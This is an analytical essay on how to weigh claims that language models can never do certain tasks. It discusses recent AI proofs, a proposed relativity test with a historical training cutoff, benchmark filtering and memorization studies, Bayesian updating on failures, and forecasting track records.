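The Riemann hypothesis, which describes how prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI in November after being open since 1859. An internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated December 4, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The conjecture said that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly, without creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly, and the main result has a proof in Lean.

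These results mostly do not refute the critics' claims as worded. Zahavy had already granted that AI was rapidly mastering deduction. He contrasts Einstein's work with theorem proving, where the goal is a specific open conjecture, and he limits his proposal to the physical sciences. Collins lists mathematics among the closed spaces in which computers can discover things. LeCun was talking about human-level intelligence as a whole. In each of the three problems, people had chosen the question, the definitions and the standard of success long before a model tried it.

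The results still raise doubts about Zahavy's scheme. A finished proof is entirely deductive, but finding one often takes more than deduction. Someone looking for an exotic sphere has to guess that a particular object will work before there is any proof that it does, and the axioms do not determine which object to try. This resembles abduction, in which one proposes a hypothesis and then checks it. Mathematicians make such guesses about four-dimensional spheres even though they, like language models, have no bodily experience of them.

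Zahavy writes that the jump is necessary in every field, and that in mathematics an abstract landscape of formal systems takes the place of the physical world. If inventing a new construction counts as a jump in that landscape, language models can make the jump. Otherwise, his theory needs a criterion for separating new constructions from new axioms that isn't just whether a machine has produced one. A reasonable criterion would be whether the work changes the questions or definitions a field uses. None of the three results clearly does that, though mathematicians have had them for only days or weeks.

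RAND's observation from 2025 is easier to judge, because RAND reported only that no example existed yet. Moshkovitz describes a completely new construction, which is the kind of example that was missing.

### Replaying Einstein's problem

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test of scientific invention. According to *agi analogy* (dsleo, 2026), developers would train a model only on knowledge up to about 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses another version, in which the knowledge stops in 1901 and the target is special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space and time.

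The Chinese article predicts that a model trained on every physics text from before 1901 would still fail to discover special relativity. It expects the model to identify the conflict between Newton's mechanics, in which speeds add up, and Maxwell's equations, which give light a fixed speed, but then to look for a solution that kept absolute time, because it learned what is reasonable from texts that assume absolute time. The article adds that a model could list many hypotheses without knowing which strange one deserved years of work, and that it has no motive of its own to question a theory.

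The choice of year matters. Einstein had his idea about falling observers in 1907, published the equivalence principle that year, and used it in 1911 to predict that gravity bends light. The training data for a model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore include the jump that Zahavy thinks the model cannot make. Einstein still needed years to find the right mathematics, but Zahavy regards that step as largely deductive. The 1901 version avoids this problem, but it also excludes Hendrik Lorentz's 1904 paper, which contained the equations that special relativity needed, so it may be harder than the problem physicists faced in 1905.

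Running either version fairly would be difficult. Only a small part of today's text dates from before 1911, so the model would be generally weaker than current ones, and if it failed, the cause might be too little training data. Adding modern mathematics problems or text written by a modern model would help, but could introduce later ideas. The prompt could also give away the answer, for example by asking for a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space.

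The model should also have to choose its own best theory, using only evidence available at the time. If it wrote ten thousand theories, a physicist today could easily recognise the right one, but nobody in 1911 could have. The model could test its theories against Mercury's orbit, as Einstein did with his in November 1915.

Failing would not show that a model is below human level, since very few physicists of the time came close to either theory. If a model with a 1911 training cut-off completed general relativity, that would confirm an ability that Zahavy mostly accepts models have. But if a model with a 1906 cut-off came up with the equivalence principle unprompted, that would refute him.

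## How should a claim of impossibility be weighed?

People who expect language models to keep improving often answer a new claim of impossibility by pointing to the old ones. Their argument has three premises:

1. Critics have said that language models could never do certain tasks.
2. Later models did most of those tasks.
3. The task now in dispute resembles the earlier ones.

Some people conclude that a later model will probably do a given task because past claims of impossibility proved wrong. That follows only if those claims are a fair sample and the conditions behind past progress continue.

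### Which claims people count

Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, stresses the difference between "can not" and "currently do not". The earlier table of claims and outcomes includes both kinds of claim. Five of the seven were about existing models or results so far, and a later success does not show that they were wrong when made. The other two each carried a condition (more data alone, and no outside help), and people still dispute whether newer models met it.

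Some firm predictions proved wrong. Alexander recalls on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to get bored with chess and prefer writing poetry. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but it could only play chess. Carlini says researchers have claimed that language models could never do certain things that an existing model could already do.

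Nobody keeps a register of claims that a task is beyond language models, so the only sample is the claims people remember. People are more likely to remember the ones that proved wrong, because those make good stories and nobody has a reason to bring up a claim that still holds.

Critics also tend to pick tasks that models nearly manage, because those failures are the surprising ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the test of easy questions, made this an explicit rule. A failure had to look absurd for so capable a model, and at least one of five models, given four tries each, had to get the question wrong at least once. If each model answered a question correctly 90% of the time and the 20 tries were independent, the question would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of meeting the second requirement. At 97% accuracy, the chance would still be 46%.

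Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, had a stricter filter. Its organisers rejected any question a leading model could already answer, which is why the first scores were so low, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Filters like these make models look worse at first than they would on similar unfiltered questions, and make later improvement look faster. They also leave little evidence about tasks far beyond current models, since few people test those.

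The third premise depends on what produced past gains. Carlini estimates that the most expensive training run cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and tens of millions five years later. Another thousandfold increase would bring a single run to tens of billions. He compares this growth with the American space programme. NASA's share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in its first seven years, and an observer in the 1960s could reasonably have expected a base on the moon. The share then halved within five years and never recovered. AI also progresses through better methods, as when GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Extrapolating from past gains still assumes that either spending or the supply of better methods will keep growing.

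So the record gives some reason to doubt a new claim of impossibility, especially about a task close to what models already do, but much less reason to expect success at a new kind of task.

### What a fixed example shows

A critic may also have been right about a weakness even if a later model passes the critic's examples. Marcus took this position in his 2022 reply to Alexander. He cared whether the same kinds of failure recurred, such as errors in physical or social reasoning, rather than whether particular prompts still produced them. He offered to bet that he and Davis, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, would find many such failures within a day. Alexander declined the bet on Astral Codex Ten because he expected them to succeed.

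The terms of that bet would have made it hard for Marcus to lose. Someone who tries 200 prompts in a day will find about 20 errors in a model that fails 10% of the time, and about two in a model that fails 1% of the time. If a few errors are enough to prove that the weakness remains, a tenfold improvement does not change the outcome. A claim about a general weakness should be supported by a failure rate, measured on questions that the critic did not pick after seeing the answers.

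The psychologist Steven Pinker used failures for another purpose in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange published on Aaronson's blog. Pinker separated an engineering question, whether bigger models are the way to humanlike AI, from a scientific one, whether people think and speak the way these models do. He regarded the failures that Marcus and Davis found as experiments on the scientific question. If a model fails where people do not, it probably works differently from a person, and a later model's success does not cancel that evidence. As further evidence of a difference, he noted that GPT-3 was trained on about half a trillion words, equal to some 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children speak fairly well after three years.

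Recent results support Pinker's distinction. Kelly and colleagues found that people were least accurate on mathematical and rule-following questions (76%) and most accurate on questions about pictures (84%). Models were most accurate on the first kind (98%) and least accurate on the second (83%). The two groups answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order is comparable. But we can still learn about how models work from such a reversal, even when their average score is close to perfect.

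Aaronson replied that the engineering question, at least, would become much clearer by 2030. He suggested watching, among other things, whether models learned to reject absurd premises and whether they could produce original mathematical proofs. By December 2026 models had proved famous conjectures, but their record of rejecting absurd premises was much worse.

### Did the improvement reach new examples?

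A model that passes a published test may have been trained on it. Researchers can check by writing new questions of the same kind, rewording old ones or changing a rule.

In early 2026, a popular way to expose chatbots' mistakes was to ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that every major model tested recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) then built 1,145 questions with the same kind of trap for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* Some asked for a plan that relied on carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres underwater. Each question included numbers that could prompt a calculation.

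The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined to go along with it 54.8% of the time. Eight models managed less than 30%. The weakness therefore extended well beyond the famous car wash question, and training a model only on that question would have left most of it in place. Wu and colleagues rewrote the questions until a strong model failed them, so these figures do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. When they removed the misleading task and asked again, models often stated the fact they had ignored, and better prompts closed much of the gap. The models had the knowledge but did not apply it, as in the experiments on latent ability.

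Other studies found improvements that were partly limited to familiar material. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on well-known logic puzzles and slightly altered versions. Models often improved only on the original wording and rarely adjusted their reasoning to the change. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) rewrote the code in Defects4J, a public collection of software bugs, without changing what the code does. All seven models fixed significantly fewer bugs, and the drop was largest for the easy ones. Memorization need not explain the whole drop, since rewritten code may be harder to read. But *BloomAPR* (2025) found direct signs of memorization in the same collection. Given a fragment of a buggy function and no web access, some newer models wrote out the whole function, in several cases more completely than older models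 did. A rising score on a public test can therefore partly reflect better recall.

Older tests show that a pass can mislead even when the model hasn't memorised the answers. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, the science journalist Ananya describes a test in which a tree falls through a roof and the model must say what "it" refers to in "I have to get it repaired". Text about repairing roofs is much more common than text about repairing trees, so word frequencies alone favour the right answer. When researchers garbled such sentences until they made no sense, a model called RoBERTa still chose correctly at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another test asked GPT-4 to add in base nine, which takes the same skill as adding in base ten but follows a different rule, so that 27 plus 62 is 100 instead of 89. GPT-4 did better than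 chance at such sums, but far worse than in base ten.

The best evidence of a general improvement comes from Kelly and colleagues, who wrote new questions and kept them private during development. Anthropic had never seen the questions, so it could not have trained on them. Of the 18 models tested, 16 came out after the questions had been collected. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 85.7% correctly on a single try, and its successor, Fable 5.2, answered 93.4%. Fewer refusals account for only about one percentage point of that gain.

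They also wrote four versions of every question. A model that lacked the underlying skill would tend to fail all four. Among the top 12 models, however, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on just one version, so in most cases the models had the skill but used it unreliably. The models still made some of the old errors. In 8% of wrong answers, they solved the familiar form of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. Three of the four human testers made a similar mistake, naming a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

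### What counts as a language model?

Tests can't settle some disputes because the two sides mean different things by "language model". In 2022 Marcus called large language models inherently weak at understanding the world "on their own", but made an exception for those combined with symbolic systems, which are programs that work with explicit facts and rules. Many current products are such combinations, in which a model may run code, search the web or submit a proof to the proof checker Lean. Marcus can say that their success confirms his view. Defenders of language models can answer that people use the whole system, and that the network determines when to call a tool and what to do with the result.

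A model might write hundreds of attempted proofs of an open conjecture, and a checking program might reject all but the last, which is correct. Whether this refutes the claim that "a language model cannot prove a new theorem" depends on the definitions of its terms.

| What the claim counts as a language model | Does the proof refute it? |
|---|---|
| A network that answers at once, with no written reasoning | No |
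| A network with written reasoning but no outside checker | Only if it could have identified the correct proof by itself |
| A network trained only to predict text | Not if its developers also used reinforcement learning |
| A network together with any programs it calls | Yes |

If both sides choose a row before they see the result, they will have little left to argue about afterward, though they may still disagree about which row matters. A mathematician who wants a proof will care about the last row, while a psychologist who studies what networks learn from text will care about the third.

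Alexander's 2022 forecasts show how much a definition can change the odds. On Astral Codex Ten, he gave a 90% chance that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) would descend in some important way from the deep learning behind GPT-3. He lowered this to 66% if the AGI also had to work without deliberately added symbolic systems of the kind Marcus favours, and to 40% if it had to work without any further major change. A single future system could meet the first condition but not the other two.

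A claim about the limits of language models can also be true but matter less than it seems, because the limit may not apply to other kinds of networks that researchers build later. The 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs an advance as large as the transformer, which was then nine years old. It applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a time will probably last about as long again. This gives a 50% chance of such an advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. These estimates are rough because the rule ignores how hard the problem is, but the point about later networks does not depend on them.

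### How much does one failure prove?

How far a failure should change someone's mind depends on how often a model would fail even if the task were possible. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes this precise. Suppose someone starts with a 30% belief that a task is impossible for a certain kind of model. If it is impossible, the model fails for certain. If it is possible, a capable model still fails with some probability f, perhaps because of a poor prompt. After a failure,

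chance that the task is impossible = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × f)

If f is 80%, the belief rises only to 35%, and if f is 20%, it rises to 68%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting beliefs. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Belief before the failure | After a failure that a capable model would show 80% of the time | After one it would show 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 21% |
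| 30% | 35% | 68% |
| 60% | 65% | 88% |

This explains why Alexander thought the early failures proved so little. By an estimate he called irresponsible, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the human brain and GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller. Systems that small might well fail whether or not a much larger one could succeed, so f was close to 1.

Repeated failures count as separate evidence only if they are independent. If a capable model would fail each of ten independent tests 80% of the time, failing all ten raises the belief that the model can't do the task from 30% to 80%. But asking the same question again adds little. Jo put the bare car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times, and it failed every time. Treating these failures as independent, with the same 80% rate and 30% starting belief, would make someone 97% sure that the model could not answer correctly. Yet a prompt that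 made the model state the situation and the goal before answering raised its score to 85%, and adding details about the user and a defined role raised it to 100%. The twenty failures had one cause, so they were closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

The same reasoning applies to a success. Suppose a developer is equally likely to have fixed a general weakness or only the published example. A pass on that example is about as likely in either case, so it leaves the odds even. If a generally improved model would pass a new variant 90% of the time, and a model patched only for the published example would pass it 20% of the time, then a pass on the variant raises the chance of a general fix from 50% to 82%.

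### How well have forecasters done?

Dated forecasts avoid some of the bias in the record because forecasters commit to them before anyone knows which claims will make good stories. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares predictions from 2022 with what happened. The 169 participants were specialists in various fields and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records). AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks.

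In the same tournament, the forecasters overestimated progress on hydrogen fuel and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimists about technology in general. The four surprises about AI probably had a common cause, since anyone who underestimated the pace of the field would have missed all of them. They should therefore count as fewer than four separate mistakes.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This gives some support to the argument from the record, but the rule did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

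A later group of forecasters did better on AI, though they erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. They were unusually optimistic about the technology, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
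| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters had to predict only about a year ahead and had a current score to start from, which made their task much easier than judging whether something will ever happen.

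Other forecasts were too optimistic. *Humanity's Last Exam* said that models could plausibly score above 50% on its test by the end of 2025, but the best score was still 48.4% on February 12, 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made a far larger error. Carlini quotes him as predicting in the 1970s that a machine with an average person's general intelligence would exist within three to eight years.

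Carlini, writing a week before he joined Anthropic, also describes his own mistake. Until about 2021 he thought of language models as toys for research, and he was fairly certain that training to predict the next token could not produce more than a few coherent paragraphs. He changed his mind when the models became very useful in his work. He still expects some obstacle to stop their rapid growth in ability, but admits he has no idea what it will be and no evidence that it exists. He gives both rapid progress and a plateau a real chance. He notes that known physics prevents a hot-air balloon from reaching the moon, but no comparable law limits language models as a whole. The theorems about transformers come closest, and they hold only under their assumptions.

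He advises anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down now which result would prove them wrong. He offered to publish a set of simple problems with any sceptic who was confident that no model would soon solve them, and estimated a chance of about 70% that a model would.

### Questions for a new claim

- Does the claim say "not yet" or "never", and does it concern one model, a kind of network or a whole system with tools?
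- What result would refute it, by what date, and who would judge?
- How did the critic choose the examples, and would the critic have reported them if the models had passed?
- How often would a model that had the ability fail this test, given the prompts, attempts and training that people have tried?
- How well do people do on the same questions under the same conditions?
- If a later model succeeds, does it also succeed on fresh examples that its developers could not have seen?
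- Is there a reason to expect the limit to last, such as a proof whose assumptions hold or information the model has no way to obtain?
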